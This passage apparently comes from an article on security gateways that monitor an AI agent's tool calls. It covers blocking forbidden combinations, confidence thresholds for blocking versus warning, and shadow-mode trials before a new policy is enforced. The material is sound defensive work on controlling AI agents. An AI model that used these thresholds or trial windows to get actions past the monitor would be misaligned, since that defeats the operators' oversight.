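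Muruaga suggests blocking forbidden combinations from the first day, because detecting them depends on configuration, not on interpreting the user's words. Checks of whether an action fits the user's intent can log or warn at first and be enforced later. Son's gateway uses both warnings and blocking permanently. It blocks a call only if the semantic check gives more than 90% confidence that the call is dangerous, and logs a warning if the confidence is between 70% and 90%.

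To keep the system protected during a trial, the operator can continue enforcing the old policy while the gateway logs the decisions the new one would have made. The operator can then enforce the new policy for a small share of tasks before extending it to the rest. A new detector, agent model or set of tools requires another trial, because the old thresholds may no longer suit the traffic.
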